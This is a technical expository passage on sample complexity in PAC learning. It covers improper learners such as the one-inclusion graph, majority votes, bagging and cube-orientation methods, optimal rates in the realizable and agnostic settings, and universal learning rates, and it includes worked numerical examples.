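For a general class, avoiding the logarithm requires an improper learner. In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found one, the *one-inclusion graph* algorithm, that is optimal on average. It predicts the label of one new point at a time.

The algorithm combines the n sample points and the new point into one set, without marking which one is new. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the labellings that H produces on these n + 1 points, and joins two labellings by an edge if they differ at exactly one point. Finally, it gives every edge a direction.

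Once the new point is chosen, the n known labels leave either one possible labelling, which the algorithm predicts, or two that differ only at the new point. In the second case, an edge joins the two labellings, and the algorithm predicts the one it points to. For example, if three edges point away from the true labelling, each edge marks a different point where the algorithm would be wrong if that point were the new one. It would be right for all the other points.

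For a class of VC dimension d, we can always direct the edges so that at most d point away from any node. Each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to be the new one, so the average error is at most d/(n + 1).

In the 101-point example, the graph is a star with the labelling "all 1" in the middle and an edge from it to each labelling that has a single 0. If all edges point to the middle, the algorithm predicts 1 whenever it has seen only 1s, like the improper learner above. If they all pointed outward, it would predict 0 at every new point and always be wrong. The algorithm makes each prediction separately, so its predictions together can form a rule outside H.

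The result about the average error does not give the right confidence term. A modified version of the algorithm needs on the order of (d/ε) log(1/δ) examples, which multiplies d by log(1/δ) instead of adding them. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is 46/ε, compared with 14.6/ε for the sum. Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm achieves the optimal sample complexity, but Aden-Ali and co-authors showed in 2023 that it doesn't always. They also proved that a majority vote among n/4 one-inclusion graphs does achieve it.

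### Classifiers that rarely err together

Hans Simon came close to closing the gap in 2015 with a different idea, which Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, explains and develops. Suppose one classifier errs on a region of probability r. A second classifier, consistent with m independent examples, has fitted about rm examples from that region. The classical bound, applied inside the region, limits the second classifier's error rate there to order d log(rm/d)/(rm). The two therefore err together with probability of order

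r · d log(rm/d)/(rm) = d log(rm/d)/m.

If the first classifier is also consistent with m examples, r is at most of order d log(m/d)/m. Then rm/d is at most of order log(m/d), so log log(m/d) replaces the factor log(m/d). With natural logarithms and m/d = 1,000,000, log(m/d) is about 13.8 and log log(m/d) is about 2.6.

A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are, so the smaller factor applies to it too. Simon used votes of 2K − 1 classifiers, which are wrong only where at least K are, and obtained a logarithm iterated K times. But his bound also contains a factor of 4^K √K, so no choice of K removes the gap completely.

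Hanneke removed it by letting the training sets overlap. The learner splits the sample into four parts, S₀ to S₃, and runs the same procedure three times on S₀. Each run adds a different pair of the other three parts to all its training sets. The run that leaves out S₁ produces a vote that is independent of S₁, and every classifier from the other two runs fits S₁. Simon's argument therefore limits how often this vote and any one of those classifiers both err. The same holds for S₂ and S₃.

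Wherever the final majority is wrong, at least one run's vote is wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the classifiers from the other two runs. If we pick a run at random, and then a random classifier from the other two, both that run's vote and the classifier are wrong there with probability at least 1/12. The error of the final majority is therefore at most 12 times the average overlap.

The logarithm disappears by induction. Leaving δ aside, assume that the votes of the smaller runs have error r of at most cd/m for some constant c. Then rm/d is at most c, and the overlap is of order d log(c)/m. Since log c grows more slowly than c, a large enough c makes 12 times this overlap smaller than cd/m, so the assumption also holds for the larger sample. Hanneke shows that c = 1,800 is enough and obtains an error of at most

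1,800(d + ln(18/δ))/(n + 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This matches the 1989 lower bound up to a constant for every class of finite VC dimension.

With n = 4⁸ = 65,536 examples, the procedure trains 3⁸ = 6,561 classifiers, each on about two thirds of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, which practitioners already used, is also optimal. Introduced by Leo Breiman in 1996, bagging draws random samples from the data with replacement, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. According to Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, 18 ln(2n/δ) such samples are enough, or about 295 for n = 65,536 and δ = 0.01.

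Bagging still trains each classifier on a sample whose size is proportional to n, which can be slow if ERM's running time grows steeply with the size of its input. Høgsgaard constructs an optimal learner that runs ERM on at most 550d examples at a time.

### A vote of three

The simplest vote splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one consistent classifier on each, and takes the majority. In 2024 Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy proved that its average error is of the optimal order d/n. Their high-probability bound had an extra factor of log log(min(n/d, 1/δ)), which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026).

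The 101-point example, extended to any number of points, shows why so few classifiers can be enough. Suppose each point except the hidden one has probability p, and each block has m examples. A single classifier can have error p until its block covers all the points, so its error can be as large as about ln(m)/m. Two classifiers err together only if they label the same point 0. If the first chooses a wrong point, the second can choose the same one only if its own block also misses it, which happens with probability about e^(−pm). The average overlap is then at most p·e^(−pm), which is at most 1/(em) for every p.

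The general proof also bounds the overlap of two classifiers, which is the probability that both are wrong on a random input X. Let u(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random block of m examples is wrong at x. Two classifiers trained on independent blocks are both wrong at x with probability u(x)², so their average overlap is the mean of u(X)².

How much of the domain can have u(x) above some level a? Let G be the region where it does, and β its probability. On average, a classifier is wrong on more than a fraction a of G. But its block contains about βm examples from G, and it fits them all. By the classical bound applied inside G, this is possible only if βm is at most of order (d/a) log(e/a). With constants, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy obtain

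P(u(X) > a) ≤ 160(d log(e/a) + 1)/(am).

The mean of u(X)² is the integral of 2a·P(u(X) > a) over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound, which leaves

(320/m) ∫₀¹ (d log(e/a) + 1) da = 320(2d + 1)/m.

The integral still contains the logarithm from the union bound, but this logarithm is large only for small a and averages 2 over all a. For a single classifier, the average error is the integral of P(u(X) > a) without the factor 2a. The 1/a then remains, so small values of a contribute a logarithm. These values correspond to points where one classifier is rarely wrong and two are even more rarely wrong together.

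Adding up the three pairs gives an average error of order d/n. To control the failure probability too, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound higher moments of the overlap. The mean of its qth power equals the mean of u(X₁, …, X_q)², where u is now the probability that one classifier is wrong at all q random test points. They add the test points one at a time. Conditioning on the classifier being wrong at the earlier points adds a term to the tail bound, equal to the logarithm of how rare that event is. A recursion keeps these terms under control and shows that the qth root of the qth moment is at most

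62,400(d + q)/m.

Choosing q as log(1/δ), rounded up, and applying Markov's inequality shows that the majority vote has error of at most

10⁷(d + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Rawal found a longer proof first, and the two authors disclose that they then used a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to explore alternatives, one of which led to this shorter recursion.

The log log factor in Simon's overlap argument came from comparing classifiers on nested samples. The new proof treats the two blocks symmetrically and does not require a bound on the first classifier's error.

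Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, find the same logarithm in an information measure. A coin toss decides which example from each of n pairs goes into the training set, and the measure is the number of bits that the learner's errors on all 2n examples reveal about the tosses. The general bound for ERM is of order d log n, whereas a randomized majority of five classifiers achieves order d. The order d bound implies an average error of order d/n, but the five classifiers must already have average error of that order, so the result isn't an independent proof of the optimal rate.

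### The constants

The lower bound (d − 1)/(12ε) has a constant of 1/12, so the 10⁷ in the theorem about three classifiers is 120 million times larger. Here is what the guarantees require for d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01:

| Result | Learner | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from one rare point | any | 390 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | SVM, for half-spaces in nine dimensions | 3,700 |
| Blumer and colleagues | any consistent learner | 83,000 |
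| Hanneke | vote over overlapping training sets | 3.1 million |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | vote of three | 15 billion |

If we compare just the terms with d, Hanneke's guarantee requires fewer examples than the 1989 bound only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷. For the vote of three, ε must be below about 10^(−376,000).

These numbers reflect how the proofs work more than how well the learners perform. In the 101-point example with 300 examples, suppose each of the three classifiers picks a random unseen point to label 0. At least two of them pick the same wrong point only about 3 percent of the time, and otherwise the vote has no error, whereas the best proper learner fails 80 percent of the time. For the average error, the known bounds are already much closer to the true constant. The one-inclusion graph guarantees an average error of at most d/(n + 1), which for large d is only about 5.4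 times the lower bound of (d − 1)/(2en).

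## The logarithmic gap when the best error is small but not zero

ERM matches the agnostic lower bound when the best error L* is a constant such as 0.2, but for some classes it needs about log(1/ε) times too many examples when L* = 0, so it must become suboptimal somewhere in between. The lower bound is of order √(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n, and ERM's guarantee exceeds it by a factor of up to √log(1/L*) in the first term and log(n/d) in the second. Until 2024, nobody knew whether the √log(1/L*) factor was real or an artefact of the chaining proof. For L* > 0, nobody had shown that an optimal learner has to be improper, and no known learner had a better guarantee than ERM.

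### Finding the rarest points

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner incurs the √log(1/L*) factor on some classes. Their proof uses a class that already appeared in the realizable setting. It has u points, and each hypothesis labels exactly d of them 0. The true label of every point is 1, so a hypothesis errs on exactly those d points. The best hypothesis is the one for which those points have the smallest total probability.

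In the realizable version, the d hidden points had probability zero, so the learner could rule out every point it saw. Now the hidden points are slightly less likely than the rest. Each hidden point has probability (1 − α)/u, and each of the others has a little more than 1/u. This makes L* equal to (1 − α)d/u, so u is about d/L*. The hard family has one distribution for each choice of the d hidden points.

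If the adversary picks the hidden points at random, a proper learner's best strategy is to put its zeros on the d points that appear least often in the sample. Take d = 10, u = 1,000, α = 0.2 and n = 100,000, so that L* = 0.008. A hidden point appears 80 times on average and an ordinary one 100 times, and both counts fluctuate by about 10. A given hidden point appears less often than a given ordinary point about 93 percent of the time. But about 17 of the 990 ordinary points appear fewer than 80 times by chance, so on average only three or four of the ten points that appear least often are hidden. Each wrong choice adds 0.0002 to the error, so the expected excess error is about 0.0013. For the same d, n and L*, the family with random labels at rare points forces an excess error of only about 0.0002.

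In general, the d lowest counts among the ordinary points are about √((n/u) log(u/d)) below the average, up to a constant, while the hidden points are only αn/u below it. The learner therefore gets many of its zeros wrong as long as α is at most of order √(u log(u/d)/n). Its excess error is of order αd/u, and substituting u = d/L* gives

√(L*d log(1/L*)/n).

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every proper learner, some member of the family leads to an excess error of this order with probability at least 1/16. The theorem holds when L* is between a constant times d log(n/d)/n and a small constant.

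The penalty in sample size is a factor of log(1/L*), which is 4.6 at L* = 0.01 and 13.8 at L* = 0.000001. As L* falls from a constant to about d/n, this factor grows from a constant to log(n/d), the factor that proper learners incur in the realizable setting. So ERM's disadvantage grows gradually as L* shrinks.

As in the realizable version, an improper learner can label every point 1. It then makes no errors, which is better than L*.

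### Pairs of good hypotheses that disagree

A learner that always answers 1 is useless under other distributions, so Hanneke and colleagues also construct an improper learner, DisagreeingExperts, that works for every class. It builds on the fact that ERM has no logarithm if any two near-best hypotheses disagree with probability at most about L*/log(1/L*). If two near-best hypotheses disagree more than that, the learner can use their disagreement. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so

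error of the first + error of the second = P(they disagree) + 2P(both are wrong).

Suppose two hypotheses each have error 0.01 and disagree with probability 0.002. Then they are both wrong with probability 0.009. Outside the region where they disagree, the best achievable error is at most about 0.009, so the remaining problem is slightly easier than the original.

The learner repeats this step on the remaining region until it finds no more such pairs, the error is small enough, or it has completed about log(1/L*) log log(1/L*) rounds. With L* = 0.01 and pairs that disagree just enough to qualify, 16 rounds reduce the best error on the remaining region to 0.0021. This is below L*/ln(1/L*), small enough to cancel ERM's logarithmic factor, so an ERM hypothesis trained on the remaining region has excess error of order √(L*d/n).

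The learner also needs a rule for the region it has set aside. Each round lowers the probability that both hypotheses are wrong by half of the probability it sets aside. Since the probability that both are wrong can't fall below zero, the whole region's probability, p, is at most about 2L*. (Hanneke and colleagues prove 8L*, which allows for estimation errors.) About pn examples fall in the region, and an ERM hypothesis trained on them has excess error of order √(d/(pn)) there. Multiplying by p gives a contribution of √(pd/n) to the overall error, which is again of order √(L*d/n).

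The final classifier checks whether the two hypotheses in any pair disagree on a new input, then uses the ERM hypothesis for the corresponding region. On the hard family above, suppose the first pair consists of two hypotheses with no zeros in common. They are never both wrong, so the learner stops after one round. The zeros of each of the two ERM hypotheses can then all lie in the region where the final classifier doesn't use that hypothesis. In that case, the final classifier labels every point 1.

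The argument breaks down when L* is very small. The learner has to divide part of its sample among the rounds, and the two hypotheses in a pair must have errors so close to the best one that their disagreement outweighs the difference. The proof needs L* to be at least of order log⁹(n/d)(d + log(1/δ))/n. Below this threshold the learner relies on plain ERM, and it uses a separate validation sample to decide between the two methods. At the threshold, ERM's excess error √(L*d log(n/d)/n) is of order log⁵(n/d)·d/n if we ignore the confidence term, and this is the source of the unusual power in the guarantee:

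√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + log⁵(n/d)(d + log(1/δ))/n.

This matches the lower bound when L* is at least log¹⁰(n/d)(d + log(1/δ))/n. Asymptotically, this leaves a gap only for very small L*. But log¹⁰(n/d) is so large that, ignoring constants, the threshold exceeds 1 until n/d reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵. Since L* cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is not yet optimal for any L* at realistic sample sizes.

DisagreeingExperts also has to know δ in advance, whereas ERM doesn't. And it may be infeasible to run, because finding two near-best hypotheses that disagree a lot can be hard even if ERM is easy. Hanneke and colleagues asked whether some learner could be optimal for every L*, or whether the true lower bound might be higher when L* is about d/n.

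### A guarantee with a multiple of L*

The lower bound is not too low at L* ≈ d/n. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, constructed a learner whose error is at most

2.1L* + O(√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n).

The logarithms are gone, but L* now has a factor of 2.1, so the guarantee allows an additional excess error of 1.1L*. For d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, it compares with the other terms as follows, ignoring constants and the confidence term:

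| L* | 1.1L* | √(L*d/n) + d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.00101 |

The factor of 2.1 adds 1.1L* to the bound on excess error. When L* is at most a constant times d/n, so is this term. No learner can guarantee an excess error of smaller order than d/n, so the factor changes only the constant in the guarantee. At L* = 0.1, however, the guarantee allows an error of 0.21 no matter how many examples the learner has.

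The factor on L* comes from voting. The learner adapts Hanneke's vote over overlapping training sets, where the majority's error was at most 12 times the average overlap between the errors of a vote and those of a single classifier. In the realizable setting, this 12 only affected the constant in front of d/n. When L* > 0, the classifiers can share the best hypothesis's errors, so the overlap can be about L*, and any such factor multiplies L*. The first version of the new learner has a factor of about 13 at this step, and its final error bound contains 15L*.

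To reduce the 15 to 2.1, Asilis and colleagues train two votes on separate data and add a tiebreaker. If at least 232/243 of the classifiers in each vote (about 95 percent) choose the same label, the learner outputs that label. Otherwise it follows the tiebreaker, an ERM hypothesis trained on examples that at least 11/243 of the classifiers in one of the votes get wrong. The learner can then err in two ways:

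- Both votes are nearly unanimous and wrong. Almost every classifier in the first vote is then wrong, so the overlap argument loses a factor of only 243/232 instead of 13. This contributes about 1.1L*.
- The votes are in doubt and the tiebreaker is wrong. ERM competes with the best hypothesis on the region where it was trained, so this contributes at most L*, plus terms of the right order.

The second bound requires the tiebreaker's region to be small, with probability of order L* + (d + log(1/δ))/n. The proof of this fails with Hanneke's three-way splits, because if only 4.5 percent of the classifiers are wrong, they could all come from one of the three branches, with no classifier from another branch erring alongside them. Asilis and colleagues therefore split the sample 27 ways. Each branch then holds only 3.7 percent of the classifiers, so at least one of the wrong ones must come from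 another branch.

The voting learner runs ERM only a logarithmic number of times. Asilis and colleagues also combine it with DisagreeingExperts, using a validation sample to choose between them. After that, the optimal rate was unknown only for L* between about d/n and log¹⁰(n/d)·d/n. Here are the guarantees at that point, with δ fixed:

| Learner | Factor on L* | Factor on √(L*d/n) | Factor on d/n |
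|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | √log(1/L*) | log(n/d) |
| Hanneke and colleagues | 1 | constant | log⁵(n/d) |
| Asilis and colleagues | 2.1 | constant | constant |

### Hidden labels and directions on a cube

In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues found a learner with a factor of 1 on L* and constants in the other two columns. The learner extends the one-inclusion graph to labels that no hypothesis fits.

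The 2ⁿ ways to label n points, including those that H can't produce, are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge joins two labellings that differ at one point. As in the one-inclusion graph, giving every edge a direction defines a rule for predicting a hidden label. If we hide each of the n labels in turn, the number of wrong predictions equals the number of edges that point away from the true labelling.

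In the realizable setting, the true labelling comes from H, so the graph only has to contain the labellings that H produces. When L* > 0, the true labelling can be any corner of the cube. No rule can do well at all of them, because the average number of outgoing edges over the whole cube is always n/2. But the learner only has to compete with the best hypothesis, so it can make more mistakes at labellings that are far from H. Let ρ be the number of errors the best hypothesis makes on the n points. The goal is a rule with at most

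ρ + O(√(dρ) + d)

outgoing edges at every labelling. Dividing by n gives the best error on the sample plus two terms of the same form as the lower bound.

Suppose there are three points and H contains only "always 0" and "always 1". The labellings 000 and 111 have ρ = 0, and the six mixed labellings have ρ = 1. The cube has 12 edges but the values of ρ sum to 6, so no rule can match the best hypothesis everywhere. If the two visible labels agree, let the rule predict the same label for the third point, so that six edges point to 000 or 111. The other six edges form a ring through the mixed labellings, and we can direct them all the same way around. Each mixed labelling then has two outgoing edges, one more than ρ.

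For larger cubes, a form of Hall's theorem reduces the problem to counting. Each labelling has a capacity, which is the maximum number of outgoing edges it may have. The edges can be directed within these capacities if and only if, for every set U of labellings, the number of edges with both ends in U is at most the total capacity of U.

Long had already directed the edges of the whole cube in the 1999 paper on changing distributions. Mathiasen and colleagues restate the result as allowing 15(ρ + d) outgoing edges at each labelling. The factor of 15 then multiplies L*, so this algorithm's error is of the right order only when L* is close to zero, as with the learner of Asilis and colleagues.

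### Bounding the number of edges

To bring the factor on ρ down to 1, Mathiasen and colleagues divide each edge between its two ends, in shares that add up to 1. They define the shares with a random experiment:

- Toss a fair coin for each of the n points, and let T be the set of points where it comes up heads.
- Pick the hypothesis with the fewest errors on T.
- For a point p outside T, this choice doesn't depend on the label of p. The two labellings that differ only at p therefore lead to the same hypothesis, which is wrong at p for exactly one of them.
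- Each labelling's share of the edge is the probability that the hypothesis is wrong at p, given that p is outside T.

Now take one labelling and any set D of points, and add up the labelling's shares for the points in D. The best hypothesis for the labelling has on average ρ/2 of its ρ errors in T, so the chosen hypothesis makes at most ρ/2 errors on T on average. It may make more errors on the points of D outside T than on those inside. But chaining limits the average difference to 30√(d|D|), because the coin tosses act as random signs. Each share is a probability given that p is outside T, which happens half the time, so both terms double. The shares add up to at most

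ρ + 60√(d|D|).

If D contains all n points, this is ρ + 60√(dn), which gives only the usual agnostic rate. Dughmi, Kalayci and York proved a bound of that kind in 2025. The new lemma holds for every D at once with the same shares, so we can choose a different D for each labelling.

Hall's condition only counts edges inside U. Suppose for simplicity that every labelling in U has the same ρ and the same number k of edges that stay inside U. Let D consist of the k points where those edges lead. Each edge has two ends, so U contains k/2 edges per labelling, and therefore

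k/2 ≤ ρ + 60√(dk).

The last term is at most k/4 + 3,600d, so k can't exceed 4ρ + 14,400d. Substituting this back into the right-hand side limits the number of edges per labelling to

ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7,200d.

The bound no longer depends on the number of points n. In a general set U, ρ and k vary, and Mathiasen and colleagues handle this by weighting the labellings. The constant then rises from 7,200 to 7,202.

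The proof uses ERM and chaining but avoids the logarithm they produced in the earlier analysis. That logarithm came from near-best hypotheses that differ from the best one on many different small regions. Here, the labelling and U determine the k points before we take the maximum over hypotheses, and chaining on k fixed points adds no logarithm.

By Hall's theorem, the fraction of hidden labels that the resulting rule gets wrong is at most

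L̂ + 120√(dL̂/n) + 7,202d/n,

where L̂ = ρ/n is the error of the best hypothesis on the sample. This holds for every sequence of inputs and labels, even if they aren't random. Only the labellings that H produces on the sampled points matter, so d can be the VC dimension of H on those points. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) needs a guarantee of this type, one that ignores any part of H that lives on a set of probability zero, and proves that a suitable learner exists.

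Mathiasen and colleagues disclose that they used OpenAI's language models to look for the lemma. They started with cutoffs and intervals in May 2026, and in July GPT-5.5 Pro suggested an argument for classes with d = 1. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol helped them with axis-parallel rectangles, and these cases led them to the general proof with the random set T. Afterwards they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the lemma without a hint for its proof, along with an outline of the remaining steps of the theorem. In 11 of 16 runs, it produced an essentially correct outline of the lemma's proof and completed the remaining steps.

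### From one hidden label to a full classifier

On random examples, the bound on hidden labels gives a learner with a small average error. A small average error doesn't control the probability of failure, since even in the realizable setting some one-inclusion rules achieve it but fail too often. Mathiasen and colleagues solve this by adapting an averaging method that Aden-Ali and co-authors introduced in 2023 for the realizable setting.

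The learner first makes the rule independent of the order of the examples by averaging its predictions over all orderings. It then applies the rule to the first k examples, the first k + 1, and so on up to the first 2k − 1, and averages the k predictions for each new input. In the analysis, each of these k rules faces a test on the next example in the sequence, which it hasn't seen. (The last rule's test uses one additional example, which the learner doesn't need.)

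We analyze these tests both backwards and forwards. Suppose we know which m examples come first but not their order. Each is equally likely to be the mth, so the chance of an error on that test equals the average error on hidden labels for this set of m examples. Applying this from the last test back to the first limits the total number of errors. In the forward direction, each new example is a fresh draw, so a rule's chance of failing its test is its true error. The average true error of the k rules therefore can't be much larger than the fraction of tests they fail. When L* is small, the random deviations in both directions are also small, of order √(L* log(1/δ)/k) + log(1/δ)/k apart from terms already in the bound.

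The average of the k predictions is a score between −1 and 1, which the learner could rescale and use as the probability of predicting 1. A deterministic classifier needs a cutoff instead. Cutting at zero, which amounts to a majority vote, can double the error compared with randomizing. If the score slightly favours the wrong label on a region of probability 0.02, a randomized prediction is wrong about half the time there and adds about 0.01 to the error, while the majority vote is always wrong there and adds 0.02. Doubling would be harmless at L* = 0, but otherwise it would bring back a factor of 2 on L*.

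Instead, the learner picks the cutoff with the fewest errors on a fresh part of the sample. If we chose the cutoff uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the expected error would equal that of the randomized prediction, so some cutoff does at least as well. Finding a good cutoff is again the problem of learning a threshold on a line, which ERM solves without the extra logarithmic factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) also selects a threshold on validation data, for hypotheses that are undefined at some inputs.

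### The rate at every L*

The final theorem holds for every class of VC dimension d ≥ 1, every distribution, every n and every δ up to 1/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is at most

L* + 7·10⁸ (√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n).

The number of examples needed is therefore of order

L*(d + log(1/δ))/ε² + (d + log(1/δ))/ε

for every fixed L*, within the usual limits of the lower bound. Improper learners can avoid the log(1/ε) factor in the realizable setting, the agnostic setting and everything in between. The learner uses neither L* nor δ, so the same classifier satisfies the guarantee at each confidence level. This also removes the need to know δ in advance, another problem that Hanneke and colleagues had left open.

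Mathiasen and colleagues credit the matching lower bound to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s, but note in a footnote that its exact form doesn't appear there. That form follows from combining the repaired bound for rare points with random labels with the earlier bounds for the confidence term and for L* = 0. In the same footnote, they credit Audibert with later improving the bound on expected error.

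The constant matters even more for the number of examples than for the error, because the first term shrinks only like 1/√n. Ignoring constants, the sample-size formula gives about 2,900 examples for d = 10 and L* = ε = δ = 0.01. Even the theorem's slightly sharper form, with 2·10⁸ and log(48/δ), needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ examples to guarantee an excess error of 0.01. By comparison, the √log(1/L*) factor that the new learner avoids is 2.1 at this L*.

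The construction is also impractical to run as written, since a cube on just 100 points has about 10³⁰ corners. The theorem doesn't settle whether bagging, which is optimal in the realizable setting and easy to run, also achieves the optimal rate when L* > 0.

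## One fixed distribution against a new one for every sample size

In the proofs so far, the adversary chooses a new distribution for each n, giving the coins a bias of about √(d/n) or the rare points a probability of about 1/n. So although a bound of order √(d/n) looks like a learning curve, it does not describe how a learner's error on one task changes as the sample grows.

### What happens when the distribution stays put

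If the d coins keep a fixed bias c, the excess error falls exponentially, as the earlier example with ten coins and 2c = 0.075 showed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of k labels at a point is wrong with probability at most e^(−2c²k). Averaging over the random number of labels at each point bounds the expected excess error by

2c · e^(−n(1 − e^(−2c²))/d).

For the ten coins, this bound halves about every 2,500 examples.

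The same happens when L* = 0. Nine rare points with probability 0.001 each force an expected error of 0.0017 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000, the same distribution forces an expected error of only 0.0000002, while a new one with nine points of probability 0.0001 each forces 0.00017. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, describe the minimax rate as the upper envelope of many learning curves. Each curve may fall exponentially even though the envelope falls only like 1/n.

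If H is finite, every curve falls at least exponentially fast. Let g be the gap between the lowest error in H and the next lowest. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) show that ERM on n examples fails to pick one of the best hypotheses with probability at most 2|H|e^(−g²n/2). A finite class can have any finite VC dimension d, so d alone doesn't determine how fast a single curve falls.

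Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, give an example where d is infinite. Each hypothesis labels a finite set of real numbers 1 and everything else 0. The learner outputs 1 only at points it has seen with label 1, so it errs only on unseen points of the true set. If that set has 500 points with probability 0.001 each, the expected error is 0.5 · 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.45 at n = 100 and 0.00002 at n = 10,000. The error falls exponentially for any fixed finite set and distribution, but no single sample size works for all of them.

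No learner can guarantee a rate faster than exponential, at least when labels may be noisy. Hanneke and Moran show this using the two-coin problem with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. For every n ≥ 5, the learner's expected excess error exceeds e⁻ⁿ/3 under one of the coins. The same two coins are used for every n, so by the pigeonhole principle, one of them is a fixed distribution under which the error exceeds this bound for infinitely many n.

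### Arbitrarily slow learning

A lower bound for a single task has to fix the distribution before the sample size. The learner first commits to a rule for every sample size n, the adversary then picks one distribution, and the error on that distribution must be large for infinitely many n. Antos and Lugosi call such a result a *strong minimax lower bound*.

If H contains all measurable rules, a single distribution can make learning arbitrarily slow. Devroye and Lugosi restate a theorem of Luc Devroye that shows this. For every learner, every sequence aₙ that tends to zero and every L* below 1/2, there is one distribution under which the expected error is at least the smaller of L* + aₙ and 1/2 for infinitely many n.

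For L* = 0, we can build such a distribution from blocks of points. Block j has total probability 2^(−j), and fair coin tosses fix the labels of its points in advance. For each block, we choose a sample size n_j large enough that aₙ is below 2^(−j)/4 for all n ≥ n_j, and divide the block into far more than n_j points. After n_j examples, the learner has seen almost none of the block and has to guess the remaining labels, which adds about 2^(−j)/2 to its error on average. Some fixed labelling then gives nearly this much error for infinitely many blocks, by an argument used again below for cutoffs.

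The sample sizes can be extremely far apart. To force an error of 1/log₁₀(n), this construction uses n₁ = 10⁸, n₂ = 10¹⁶ and n₃ = 10³². Even with this H, some learners' expected error tends to zero for every realizable distribution, but nobody can say in advance how many examples they will need to reach a given error.

### Cutoffs are hard at every scale

For half-spaces, balls and many other classes, Antos and Lugosi prove that one distribution can force an error of order 1/n. Their proof starts with cutoffs, with the inputs uniform on [0, 1] and the true cutoff chosen uniformly at random. The n examples and one new point divide the interval into n + 2 gaps. The sample looks the same whether the cutoff lies in the gap just to the left of the new point or the gap just to the right, but the new point's label is different. The learner must mislabel the new point in one of these two cases, so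 its average error is at least the average length of the shorter gap, which is 1/(2(n + 2)).

With k separate segments, each with its own cutoff, each segment gets about n/k examples, and the average error is at least about k/(2n).

This is still an average over cutoffs, but unlike the biases and rare points above, the cutoffs are drawn at random in the same way for every n. For any cutoffs, the new point is next to one of them with probability at most 2k/(n + 1), so the part of the error that the proof counts is never more than about four times its average. At every n, at least about a seventh of all choices of cutoffs are therefore bad, meaning that their error is at least half the average. If every choice were bad for only finitely many n, that share would shrink to zero. So some fixed choice is bad for infinitely many n.

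A more careful version of the argument shows that for every learner there are fixed cutoffs for which, for any η > 0, the expected error exceeds

(1 − η)k/(2n) for infinitely many n.

The VC dimension of this class is k, and the one-inclusion graph algorithm guarantees an average error of at most k/(n + 1). A single task can therefore force an error about half as large as the best possible guarantee.

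With a cutoff, one fixed distribution can stay hard at every sample size because some of the cutoff's position always remains unknown. A learner with n examples knows the position to within about 1/n, so ten times as many examples reveal roughly one more decimal digit, and the next digit is still unknown. In a finite class there are only finitely many digits to learn, so the error eventually falls exponentially.

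The condition that no cutoff is much worse than average is necessary. Antos and Lugosi consider hypotheses that each assign the label 1 to a single positive integer, and they draw the true integer at random from a long-tailed distribution. For each fixed integer, a suitable learner's error falls exponentially in n, but the average error falls only like a power of n because rarer and rarer integers dominate the average as n grows.

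The bound also holds for any class that can cut k disjoint curves independently, each at any position. In m-dimensional space, k is m for half-spaces, m + 1 for balls, and 2m for axis-parallel boxes and ellipsoids. The VC dimension of half-spaces is m + 1, so for them a bound in terms of k is almost as strong as one in terms of the VC dimension.

The confidence term also remains with a fixed distribution. For one segment and a small fixed δ, for every learner there is a cutoff such that, again for infinitely many n, the error is at least about log(1/(2δ))/(5.5n) with probability about δ.

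The error is large at more than a few isolated sample sizes. Antos and Lugosi show this by counting mistakes when the learner predicts each new label from all earlier examples. For some fixed cutoffs, the expected number of mistakes among the first n predictions is nearly (k/2) ln n or more for infinitely many n. With k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this lower bound is about 69 mistakes, and the known upper bound is 139. If the error fell exponentially, the total would stay finite. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth stated a similar bound in 1994 for one fixed target and every n, but Antos and Lugosi point out that the 1994 proof has the quantifiers in the wrong order and lets the target depend on n.

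### Universal rates

The examples so far include curves of order e⁻ⁿ, curves of order 1/n and arbitrarily slow ones. Bousquet and colleagues proved that in the realizable setting there is nothing in between. They say that H is learnable at the *universal rate* R if a single learner exists such that, for every allowed distribution, its expected excess error is at most

C · R(cn) for all n,

where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. The rate is optimal if no learner can guarantee a faster one. For every class with at least three hypotheses, the optimal rate in the realizable setting is e⁻ⁿ, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

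Two kinds of infinite tree determine which rate applies. A *Littlestone tree* has a point at each node and two edges below it, one for each label (0 or 1) of that point. Every finite path from the root must match some hypothesis in H. For cutoffs on the real line, binary search gives an infinite tree, with 0.5 at the root, 0.25 and 0.75 below it, and so on. Cutoffs on the natural numbers have no infinite tree, because if the number at the root has label 1, only finitely many cutoffs remain, too few for an infinite subtree.

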